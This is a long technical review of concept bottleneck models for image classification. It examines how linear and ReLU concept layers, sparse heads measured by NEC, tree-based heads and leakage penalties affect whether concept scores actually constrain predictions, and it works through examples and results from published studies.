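The head multiplies the concept scores by W_f, so the class scores are

W_f c = W_f (Bh + b) = (W_f B) h + W_f b.

There is no non-linear function between B and W_f, so W_f B is again a single matrix, and the head can undo B just as it could undo W_c. The row-space condition still applies, with the hidden units h in place of the backbone's features z. If B has as many independent rows as there are hidden units, a head on the concept scores can reproduce every linear classifier on the hidden units.

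One can also count the first matrix and the ReLU as part of the backbone, which leaves a linear concept layer B and a linear head. By the team's own definition, this model has the linearity problem. A ResNet-50 already contains dozens of ReLUs, and linear CBMs built on it still reach high accuracy with random strings as concepts, so it would be surprising if one more ReLU below the concept scores made a fundamental difference.

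This also weakens the claim by Tapli and colleagues that early CBMs used non-linear encoders to avoid the problem. The bird models of Koh and colleagues had a deep, non-linear network before the concepts, but in the sequential and joint versions its last layer was linear and passed unbounded scores directly to a linear head. These models differed from label-free CBMs in that the whole network was trained with human attribute labels.

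### A ReLU encoder can copy a linear one

The hidden units might still lose so much of z that there is nothing useful left for the head to recover. The ReLU does not force this to happen. Take the earlier example, in which the features are z1 and z2 and a good class score is 3z1 + z2. Let the encoder have two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(z1 + z2) and h2 = ReLU(z1 − z2),

and two concepts, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. An image with z1 = 2 and z2 = 1 has hidden units of 3 and 1, and so concept scores of 4 and 2. A head with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, which is correct. An image with z1 = 1 and z2 = 2 should get a class score of 5. But z1 − z2 is now −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both concept scores are 3 and the head gives 6. Here the ReLU has destroyed some information.

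A bias prevents this. Suppose that both hidden units add 10 before the ReLU:

h1 = ReLU(z1 + z2 + 10) and h2 = ReLU(z1 − z2 + 10).

For the second image, the hidden units are 13 and 9. The first concept score becomes h1 + h2 − 20 = 2 and the second becomes h1 − h2 = 4. With the same weights as before, the head gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. For the first image, the hidden units are 13 and 11, the concept scores are 4 and 2, and the class score is 7. The ReLU is still there, but it has no effect because none of its inputs are negative.

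The same trick works for any linear encoder and any finite set of images. With large enough biases, a ReLU encoder of the same width gives each of them the same concept scores as the linear encoder. So for every linear CBM that classifies well from random strings, there is a ReLU CBM that classifies equally well from the same strings. Tapli and colleagues' claim that the model "cannot bypass the concept bottleneck through matrix composition" is therefore wrong as a claim about what the architecture allows. Training may not find such a solution, and their results suggest that it didn't, but in that case the 25 points are evidence about training.

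### A non-linear function between the concepts and the head

Would the arrangement in the abstract work better? The class scores would then be

W_f ReLU(W_c z + b),

and the two matrices would no longer multiply into one. But large biases would make this ReLU harmless too. Even without them, each concept would still give the head some information about the features, and the concepts would number in the thousands. Machine-learning researchers have long used layers of random ReLU units with a trained linear head as classifiers in their own right, and these can be quite accurate. An invertible function such as tanh is no safer if the head is flexible enough to invert it.

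*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* describes a design with a non-linear function between the concept scores and a sparse linear head. The function sets all but a few scores to zero, and the ones it keeps differ from image to image. It was added because a sparse head limits the number of concepts per class but not per image. In existing models, typically 90% of the available concepts, up to about 4,200, affected the classification of a single image.

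No single matrix describes such a model for all images. However, if the concept scores are linear in the features, the class scores are also linear for any group of images for which the model keeps the same concepts. The restriction on the head comes from the small number of scores that get through. A non-linear function that let all 4,200 scores through would restrict it much less.

### How far linear models depend on the concept set

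Tapli and colleagues also understate how much a linear CBM depends on its concept set, because a handful of concepts gives the head too little information to classify accurately. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random concept layers on CIFAR-100 and found that accuracy approached that of the unrestricted classifier only as the number of random concepts grew. CBMs with concepts from the usual sources were about as accurate as random concept layers of the same size, so the choice of words hardly mattered.

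Three numbers matter in the experiment with 2,500 strings: the number of concepts (K), the number of backbone features (2,048), and the number of entries in the vision-language model's image vector (e).

For common versions of CLIP, e is 512 or 768. Each target score is a weighted sum of the e entries of the vision-language model's image vector, so the encoder has to predict K such sums from the backbone's features. Under mean squared error, the best prediction of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the best predictions of its parts. A perfectly trained encoder is therefore equivalent to estimating the image vector from the backbone's features and then taking K weighted sums of the estimate.

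Only the second step involves the vocabulary. If the text vectors have rank e, which requires at least e concepts, the head can undo this step and recover the estimated image vector. It can then represent the same classifiers with random strings as with GPT-3 concepts. This explains the linear result without assuming that the concept scores preserve all 2,048 features.

It also means that a linear CBM of this kind is not quite a linear probe on the backbone. If e is below 2,048, the head can use only e combinations of the features. This may partly explain why the linear CBM scored 87.96% and the probe 91.30%, though the penalty on the head's weights could also explain the difference.

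### What could explain the 25 points

The same reasoning applies to a ReLU encoder, because the rule about weighted sums also holds for non-linear predictions. With enough hidden units and ideal training, the encoder would form the best possible estimate of the image vector and output K weighted sums of it. The head could again recover the estimate from either vocabulary. The 25-point difference should then vanish, apart from the effect of the penalty on the head's weights. It did not, so the encoder was probably far from this ideal.

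One possible reason is that random strings make poor training targets for the hidden units. Suppose the vision-language model's image vector has two uncorrelated entries, v1 and v2, each with a variance of 1, and the text vectors for two random strings are nearly the same, so that the target scores are v1 + 0.1v2 and v1 − 0.1v2. An encoder that predicts v1 for both strings explains 99% of the variance, and learning v2 would barely reduce its error. But without v2, the head can't predict a label that depends on it. With the targets v1 + v2 and v1 − v2, ignoring v2 would leave half of the variance unexplained, so training would soon correct it. GPT-3 concepts, which come from prompts about the classes, may be more like this second pair.

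On this account, the concept set matters because it provides a training signal for the hidden units. Better targets produce better features, which the head can then use as a code, just as it used the backbone's features.

This account doesn't explain why the linear encoder, which learned from the same targets, lost almost no accuracy. The difference may come from how ReLU units fail. A unit whose input is negative for every image always outputs zero, so it carries no information and ordinary training can't fix it. A linear unit can't fail in this way. The large variation between runs fits this kind of explanation, because the runs differed only in their random starting weights. If accuracy were limited because the strings are meaningless, we would expect every run to end up near the same limit. With GPT-3 concepts, the ReLU lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, which also suggests that the hidden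 layer loses useful information whatever the vocabulary.

Even if accuracy reliably tracked the relevance of a concept set, it would not show that each score has the right name, because swapping the names of two scores changes no predictions in a ReLU CBM either.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

Two experiments that need little compute could separate the two explanations. The more direct one is to train a linear probe on the hidden units of an encoder that learned from random strings. If the probe also scores about 60%, the encoder lost the information before it computed the concept scores. The other is to keep the hidden units from the GPT-3 model, refit only the last matrix B to random strings, and train a new head.

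| Experiment on ImageNet100 | If the concept scores block the bypass | If the hidden units cause the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden units trained with random strings | Well above 60% | About 60% |
| Hidden units from the GPT-3 model, last matrix refitted to random strings | About 60% | About 85% |
| Much wider hidden layer, random strings | Stays near 60% | Rises towards 85% |

The second prediction in the right-hand column assumes that B has enough independent rows. Whether it does depends on the number of hidden units, which Tapli and colleagues do not report. If there were more hidden units than random strings, the head could not recover all the hidden units, and the concept layer could have caused some of the drop. Varying the number of strings and the hidden width together would show whether this happened.

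Training on shuffled targets would give a useful baseline. In the simplest version, each training image gets the SAIL scores of another image chosen at random, so the targets contain no information about the image. If the resulting CBM still classified far better than chance, its accuracy would have to come from features that remain in the hidden units, since the encoder would have learned nothing about any concept. In a second version, each image gets the scores of another image from the same class, which keeps the class information but removes details specific to the image. If accuracy hardly changed, the encoder would need only the class information in its targets, not correct concept scores for each image.

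None of these experiments tests whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. One way to test this is to replace the trained head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which the true concepts are known. A label-free CBM with CLIP targets and a linear concept layer was 99% accurate with its trained head and 54% accurate with the fixed one. If a ReLU makes the model rely on the concepts as named, adding one should bring the fixed head's accuracy closer to the trained head's.

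## The view that too many concepts cause the bypass and a sparse head limits it

A linear head can undo a linear concept layer only if it has enough concepts. One could therefore keep both layers linear and limit how many concepts the head uses. On this view, the main fault of published CBMs is that they have hundreds or thousands of concepts. With only a few, accuracy would depend on what the concepts mean.

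The view goes back to an experiment with random words in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). Yan, Wang and colleagues used CLIP to score photographs of 200 bird species (CUB, the dataset from the original CBM paper) against lists of phrases, and trained a linear head on the scores. One list contained attributes from GPT-3, and another contained random phrases of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 phrases in each list, the random phrases were as accurate as the attributes. Cutting the random list to 256 phrases reduced accuracy only slightly, but with 64 it was much less accurate than the attributes.

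They also tried a list of near-synonyms, made by putting one to three random colours in front of "wings". These phrases did worse than random words when the list was long and better when it was short. This is expected from the algebra. The text vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" are probably close to parallel, so a long list of such phrases preserves less of the image vector than a long list of unrelated words. With a short list, no choice of words preserves much, and it helps if the few scores relate to birds.

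Yan and colleagues conjectured that random words work because their CLIP vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so that 512 of them preserve all the information in a 512-dimensional image vector. Linearly independent vectors would be enough. (In a different setting, CLIP classification with no trained head, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, found that adding random words or characters to the class names matched adding GPT-3 descriptions, at 58.57% and 58.56% on average.)

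More recent models have the same problem. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues, post-hoc CBMs, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs only marginally outperformed random concept layers of the same size. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, CUB and artificial images of coloured shapes. The team also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random concept scores, and the reconstruction error fell steadily as they added concepts.

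### Counting the concepts that each class uses

One of the two ways to make concepts scarce is to shorten the whole list, as Yan and colleagues did. They used the class labels to learn a small set of vectors, then replaced each vector with the nearest GPT-3 attribute. With only 32 attributes, all used for every species, they reached 60.27% accuracy on the 200 species.

Srivastava and colleagues instead kept a long list and limited how many concepts each class may draw on. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC). For a head W_f with C classes and K concepts,

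NEC(W_f) = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_f)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and the bracket counts 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. If three classes have 4, 5 and 6 non-zero weights, the NEC is 5. The heads of the original label-free CBMs had between 25 and 35.

To reach a chosen NEC, they train the head repeatedly with the elastic-net penalty. They start with a penalty so strong that very few weights are non-zero, then weaken it step by step so that the head uses more concepts. They take the head whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the two match. Because NEC is an average, some classes use more than five concepts and some fewer, though most classes in their models were close to five.

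They chose five so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. This is a sensible reason, but it concerns readability, and nothing in their Theorem 4.1 implies that a bypass stops at five.

The theorem helps explain why a low NEC should hurt random concepts. Suppose the backbone has 1,024 features that vary equally in every direction. A head that uses 1,024 random concepts can reproduce any class score exactly. Five random concepts fixed in advance would explain on average 5/1,024 of the variation in a class score, or about 0.5%. A sparse head does better because training can select, for each class, the five of the 1,024 concepts that best match the class score. By a rough calculation, those five would explain about 4.5%. So sparsity greatly reduces how much random concepts can explain, but having a longer list to select from recovers some of the loss.

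### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues compared several models at NEC 5, all on features from the same version of CLIP:

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% |
| Yan and colleagues | 53.72% | 14.64% | 3.77% | 3.63% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% |
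| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% |

LaBo takes its concepts from a language model and scores them with CLIP. The team's own model, VLG-CBM, has a concept layer trained on the output of an object detector.

The best evidence for this view is that VLG-CBM is more than twice as accurate as random concepts on CIFAR-100 at NEC 5. Schmalwasser and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two at equal K, but the findings are compatible. Accuracy with a long concept list and a permissive head depends only on whether the scores jointly preserve the features. When the head is limited to five concepts per class, individual scores have to be informative about individual classes, and most random scores are not.

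The low figures for the model of Yan and colleagues are weaker evidence. Its head connects every class to every concept, so at an NEC of 5 all 200 species share the same five concepts, while with the random layer each species can use a different five out of 512. The comparison mostly shows that limiting the concepts per class works better than limiting the whole list.

Random concepts also remain far above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The limit has to be tight to have much effect. Srivastava and colleagues also report averages over six levels of NEC from 5 to 30, which imply that random concepts average about 79% on CIFAR-10 between NEC 10 and NEC 30. Later researchers have adopted the measure but not always the same limit. The main comparison in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds NEC near 30, where a good result is much weaker evidence about the concepts.

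VLG-CBM's accuracy may partly reflect how it gets its concept labels. For a photograph of a crow, it runs the detector only on the concepts that a language model listed for crows, and marks every other concept as absent. The labels therefore contain information about the class even if the detector makes mistakes. If the detector marked every concept it checked as present, the label for "black wings" would mean only that the photograph belongs to one of the species with "black wings" on its list. A concept layer that learned such labels would be very useful to a sparse head. Accuracy at NEC 5 therefore doesn't show whether VLG-CBM's concept scores match their names.

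### What the top five concepts leave out

A low NEC also makes explanations of a CBM's decisions less likely to mislead, and this advantage does not depend on random concepts. People often explain a decision by listing the concepts that contributed most, where a contribution is the concept's score multiplied by its weight. The list is misleading if hundreds of smaller contributions decide the outcome.

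To see how often this happens, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed:

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained at NEC 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| Yan and colleagues | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM's figure is low almost by construction, since its head had about five weights per species. For one bird, each of LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 to the class score, while all the others together contributed 41.25, so the top five explain little about that prediction.

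Restricting LaBo to NEC 5 makes its list of contributing concepts complete, but the concepts may still not make sense. For one yellow bird, the largest contribution came from the absence of a concept about being called the "sea sparrow", and another came from a "series of high, thin 'peeps'", which no photograph can show. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that wrong and unhelpful explanations remain at NEC 5.

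NEC also restricts some models more than others, because it counts weights per class. At NEC 5, a model with two classes can use at most ten different concepts, while one with a thousand classes can use up to 5,000. The ImageNet comparison had 4,096 random concepts, so a head at NEC 5 could still use every one of them for at least one class. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) object that NEC leaves models with few classes too small a vocabulary. They propose counting the concepts that contribute to each decision instead, which keeps explanations short without capping the total number of concepts.

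One could also split the decision into steps, as in *Concept Flow Models* (2026), where the classes form a tree and each branching point has its own concepts. An ordinary CBM on d features needs on the order of d random concepts to keep the classes separable. A tree with m branching points needs on the order of md, because the branching points don't share concepts, so a bypass requires more concepts. But if the features vary in far fewer than d directions, each branching point may also need far fewer random concepts.

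### Backbones trained on the same classes

The strongest evidence against relying on sparsity is in the same paper by Srivastava and colleagues. They repeated the bird experiment with a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, that had already learned to classify the 200 species. At NEC 5, the accuracies were:

| Concept layer | CLIP features | Features trained on the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.37% | 68.91% |
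| Label-free CBM | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 75.79% |

A head with about five random concepts per species kept nine-tenths of the unrestricted ResNet-18's 76.70% accuracy and beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. This counts against Srivastava and colleagues' suggestion that accuracy at NEC 5 measures how much meaning a concept layer has learned, because by that measure random directions would have more meaning than concepts trained to match CLIP's scores for phrases about birds.

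The likely explanation is that the network was trained to classify bird species, which tends to give photographs of one species similar features and to move different species apart. Almost any direction in its feature space then gives all the crows nearly the same score. For each species, the head can select, from 512 random directions, five on which that species has an extreme score. Few other species will have extreme scores on the same five.

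For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that the scores on 512 random concepts each have a variance of 1 across photographs and are roughly independent. The score for a species adds up the scores on the five concepts where the species' average is furthest from zero, with signs chosen so that all five count in its favour.

If 90% of the variance lies between species and 10% within them, a photograph scores about 13.6 for its own species, give or take 0.7. Its scores for the 199 other species scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The highest of these is usually about 6, so the correct species nearly always gets the highest score.

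If only 10% of the variance lies between species, a photograph scores about 4.5 for its own species, give or take 2.1. The highest score for any other species is still about 6, so the prediction is usually wrong. General-purpose features such as CLIP's are probably closer to this case, because they also reflect the background, the pose and the light. The percentages are illustrative, but anyone with the two backbones could measure the real ones.

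Results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet support the same conclusion. With this backbone, random concepts at NEC 5 reached 41.49% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 18.04% with CLIP features. On Places365, whose scene classes the backbone was not trained on, they reached only 17.57%. Places365 is harder for every model, so the two datasets aren't directly comparable, but VLG-CBM's accuracy falls by a smaller proportion, from 73.15% to about 42%.

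The reason the label-free CBM did worse than random directions is less clear. It had fewer concepts to choose from, about 200 in the original version, and many of them, such as a yellow head, apply to dozens of species. Concepts that birdwatchers use for many species may be worse than meaningless directions for picking out one species with five weights.

Accuracy at NEC 5 is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of random concepts at the same NEC and on the same backbone. VLG-CBM is more accurate with bird-trained features than with CLIP features, but its lead over random concepts is smaller, at 7 points instead of 35.

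### Which concepts a sparse linear head selects

A sparse head could still be useful if it reliably picked the relevant concepts out of a mixed list. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, argue that linear heads do this badly. A class score often barely changes until a concept's score passes a threshold, then rises steeply and levels off. A straight line fits this shape poorly, so a linear head uses other concepts, relevant or not, to correct the fit.

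Their toy example makes the point with two concepts. The score g1 of the relevant concept is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class score is zero until g1 reaches 0.5, and 10(g1 − 0.5) after that. The other concept has no effect on the class, but its score g2 leaks information about g1. It equals 1 − 2g1 when g1 is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. For every value of g1, the class score is then exactly

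10g1 + 5g2 − 5.

For example, g1 = 0.2 gives g2 = 0.6 and a class score of 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. With a little noise added, a linear head explains 80% of the variation in the class score from g1 alone and 94% from both concepts, so including the irrelevant one improves the fit considerably.

Their alternative replaces the linear head with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. They then use the Hoeffding decomposition to split the trees' combined output into a sum of curves, one for each concept, and keep only the concepts whose curves vary most, as many as the chosen NEC allows. In the toy example, this explained 99% of the variation and left g2 with an almost flat curve.

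For the main test, they injected leakage into real concept lists. They took each concept's CLIP scores, set the highest 20% to the 80th percentile, and added random noise. They then added each degraded copy to the list as a new concept, doubling the list's length. They call the copies irrelevant because a degraded copy of "beak" contains no information about the class that "beak" itself lacks. Unlike Roman law, however, the copies do bear on the task.

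At NEC 5, the copies made up the following shares of the concepts that each head selected:

| Dataset | Sparse linear head | Tree-based head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on swapped backgrounds, 2 classes) | 78% | 0.0% |
| xView (overhead images, 3 classes) | 59% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 0.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 50% | 0.0% |
| RESISC (overhead images, 45 classes) | 42% | 3.5% |
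| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 1.4% |
| CUB | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 3.8% |

Half of the list were degraded copies, so they would make up about 50% of a random selection. On four of the eight datasets, they made up a larger share of the linear head's selection. The tree-based head was selective without losing much accuracy. It scored higher than the linear head on ImageNet (60.5% against 41.2%) and slightly lower on CUB (40.4% against 44.1%).

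The design of the test probably favours trees. If s is a concept's score and q its 80th percentile, then without the noise the original minus its copy is

s − min(s, q) = max(s − q, 0),

which is zero up to a threshold and then rises. The copies give a linear head exactly the kind of bend it lacks. A tree can put a threshold anywhere on the original score, so a clipped and noisy copy offers it nothing new. The result therefore shows that linear heads will use leakage that compensates for their straight lines, but not that they prefer every kind of leakage. When Bénard and colleagues squared the scores instead of clipping them, the copies made up only 12% of the linear head's selection on Waterbirds, but 78% on RESISC. Doubling the variance of the noise also mattered. On CIFAR-10 at NEC 10, it reduced the linear head's share of copies from 50% to 11%. The tree-based head selected fewer copies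 in all of these variants.

There is also evidence from models without injected leakage. On CIFAR-10 at NEC 10, the linear head's positive concepts for "frog" included "ratline" (part of a ship's rigging), "horse's foot" and "feline". Bénard and colleagues marked 13 of the head's positive concepts as clearly irrelevant and set their contributions to zero, which reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. For the tree-based head they marked five, and accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 95.1%. Five seems too low, because that head's positive concepts include "brains" and "lubber's hole" for cars, "pennon" and "gymnastic apparatus" for trucks, "ruminant" for birds and "syrinx", a bird's vocal organ, for deer. Still, the linear head's accuracy dropped by a large amount even though the model used only ten concepts per class.

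A better head can only select from the concept scores it receives. The theorem behind the tree-based head assumes that no concept score is fully determined by the others. This assumption fails when there are more concepts than dimensions in CLIP's image vector, as with RESISC and ImageNet here. Even where the theorem holds, it covers only information that one listed concept leaks about another. On the satellite images, the tree-based head counted "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" in favour of forest. Bénard and colleagues suspect that CLIP associates the blue-green colour of forests with water. If so, the error is already in the concept score that the head receives.

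## The view that concept scores carry undeclared information whatever the architecture

On a third view, the underlying fault is in the training objective for the concept scores, which a sparse head or an extra ReLU leaves unchanged. That objective trains the "black wing" score to predict whether the wing is black, but doesn't penalize it for also varying with the bird's species, its pose or the light. On this view, the linear bypass is just the case in which the extra information is easiest to extract.

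Two groups made the central observation behind this view in 2021, several years before the experiments with random strings. Almudévar and colleagues have stated the view most fully.

### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

The definitions of leakage use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit, and a choice among 200 equally common species has log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Write Y for the label, C for the true values of all the concepts and S for the model's scores. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. Then

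task leakage = I(S; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, S).

This is how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true value of every concept.

Inter-concept leakage is about what one concept's score reveals about another concept. For concepts j and k it is

I(S_j; C_k | C_j) = H(C_k | C_j) − H(C_k | C_j, S_j).

Black wings and black bellies often go together, so even a perfect score for black wings is informative about the belly. Only information beyond what a perfect score would carry counts as leakage.

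*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Suppose a model gives every cat 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and every dog 0.90 for fur and 0.92 for tail. All these scores round to the correct "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. If half the animals are cats, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the label. The scores remove all of it, so the task leakage is one bit. Inter-concept leakage is zero because both concepts are true of every animal, which leaves no uncertainty about them.

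This works because a probability can carry much more information than a yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. A probability with two decimals, such as 0.83, is one of 101 possible values and can convey up to 6.7 bits. Of these values, 51 lie between 0.50 and 1.00 and round to "yes". Two scores that both mean "yes" therefore have 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own.

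Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. A classifier's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no. With the usual sigmoid function, a probability of 0.83 corresponds to a raw score of about 1.6, and 0.95 to about 2.9. Two birds with equally black wings can get these different probabilities because they differ in some other way that affects the concept layer's output. Like tanh, the sigmoid is invertible, so it doesn't remove this information.

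### Early evidence from knees, birds and digits

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, trained CBMs on the knee x-rays from the original CBM paper, using only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained CBMs had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. So a single score, supposedly for one clinical sign, contained most of what the model had learned about the grade.

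They thought sequential training would not lead the concept layer to carry undeclared information, because that layer is never trained on the grades. Their figures still suggest a small leak, since the sequential model's error was never higher than the true concept's and was 0.09 lower for one concept.

They also used saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by how strongly it affects a chosen output. In the bird models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. This was true of both the independent and joint models.

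Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but the maps can't establish this. They themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for CBMs. Another possible explanation is that the labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a model can predict the labelled leg colour by recognising the species from any part of the bird, even if the legs are out of the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation. Its experiments with artificial images and detailed labels found that accurate concept labels and varied combinations of concepts are critical for concept predictors to rely on the relevant parts of an image.

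In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found a clearer case of leakage in sequential training. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values were useless for the task. A head trained on the two predicted probabilities should have been right 50% of the time, but was right 69% of the time.

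The leak is modest when measured in bits. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, 69% accuracy implies that the scores convey at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to tell odd from even. They convey this information because the scores for "four" and "five" preserved much of the main direction in which the images vary, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. Position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

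This experiment matters for the argument about linear layers because information leaked even though the matrices could not collapse into one. The concept network and the head each had two hidden layers of ReLUs, with a sigmoid between the two networks.

In another experiment with artificial data, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy, while a head on the predicted scores reached 95.9%. Putting a sigmoid between the scores and the head reduced this to 89.5%. The non-linear function therefore made the leaked information less useful, but most of the advantage over the true concepts remained.

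Mahinpei and colleagues also produced inter-concept leakage, using three independent quantities and a label that depended on whether at least two of them were positive. The concept list covered only the first two quantities. The true yes-or-no values of those two concepts allow 75% accuracy at best, because they determine the label only when they agree. A jointly trained CBM was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two scores ranked a case with the missing third concept above a case without it about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. Adding a spare, unlabelled score for the missing concept did not help, because in some runs it learned something else.

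### The Minimal CBM and its loss

Almudévar and colleagues propose to add the missing penalty. For one image, the loss of their Minimal CBM is

task loss + β Σ_j (concept loss for j) + γ Σ_j (s_j − t_j)²,

where s_j is the score for concept j, and t_j is a target that depends only on the concept's true value. For yes-or-no concepts, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

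The first two parts are the ordinary joint-training loss, with β in place of λ. They favour scores that contain information about the label and about their own concepts. The last part penalises any difference between the scores of two images with the same concept value. If black-winged crows and black-winged cormorants must both score 3, the score can't help to distinguish them.

The squared distance comes from an information bottleneck, a way of training a representation to keep the information about one thing and discard the rest. The aim is to reduce I(S_j; X | C_j), the information that a score S_j contains about the image X beyond the value of its concept C_j. If this is zero for every concept, both kinds of leakage are zero too, because the scores depend on the label and on other concepts only through the image.

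This quantity is hard to compute, so Almudévar and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. The model adds noise with variance 1 to each score, which obscures small differences between images. The bound is then the average of (s_j − t_j)²/2, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits.

Suppose that half of all black-winged birds score 2.6 and the other half 3.4. Without noise, the score would reveal which half a bird belongs to, which is one bit. With noise, the squared distance of 0.16 from the target limits the leak to about 0.12 bits. But 112 such scores could together leak up to 13 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. The penalty therefore rules out a code for the species only if it keeps the scores very close to their targets.

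To test the method, they left some attributes of each dataset off the concept list. They measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these attributes, beyond what the true concepts did. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM at the highest value of γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain artificial scenes, where the task is to name an object's shape, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

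| Dataset | Leak, ordinary CBM | Leak, Minimal CBM | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | Task accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On artificial scenes, removing the leak reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to between 25% and 30%, so the ordinary CBM had identified the shapes almost entirely from information outside its concept list. On Shapes3D, its concept scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. In the Minimal CBM, this leak was zero at every penalty setting.

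The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10 the leak hardly changed, and on the birds it fell by little more than the variation between runs. The penalty was also lighter for photographs, with γ between 0.3 and 0.5 compared with 5 for the artificial scenes, so a heavier one might have removed more. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the leak completely remains difficult for varied images.

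The claim that there was "never a bottleneck" is right about the usual training loss, but it is less convincing as a description of trained models, since an ordinary CBM's leak on AwA2 was only 1.4%.

The penalty also has a side effect when a concept isn't visible. If a bird's belly is hidden, a reasonable score for "yellow belly" would be around 0, to show that the model is unsure. The penalty discourages this score because it is midway between −3 and 3. When the labels are the same for a whole species, the model can most reliably reduce the penalty by recognising the species from the visible parts and inferring the belly colour from that.

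### Binary scores

A simpler remedy is to pass the head only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues train the head of their binary models on the true concept values. At test time, the model samples 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the head's predictions. They also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted, so it can learn which concepts tend to occur together.

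On the birds they counted how often a model got all 112 attributes right at once, a much stricter measure than average concept accuracy:

| Model | All attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Binary | 68.0% | 79.5% |
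| Binary, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model almost never predicted every attribute correctly, yet it predicted the species as accurately as the best binary model. Correcting its concepts by hand also made its species predictions worse, but improved those of the binary models. The comparison of species accuracy is not entirely fair, because the heads that took probabilities as input were linear, while the binary models' heads had a hidden layer of 200 units.

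A binary score that always matches its concept can't leak anything, so leakage can come only from its mistakes. If each of 112 attributes is 96.6% accurate, as in the independent models of the original CBM paper, the pattern of mistakes could convey up to 24 bits, though most of the mistakes are probably noise. In the models of Havasi and colleagues, the head also can't learn a code from these mistakes, because independent training doesn't expose it to them. It could learn one if it were trained on predicted binary values.

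With joint training and a weak concept loss, eight binary scores would be enough to give each of 200 species its own code, because they have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

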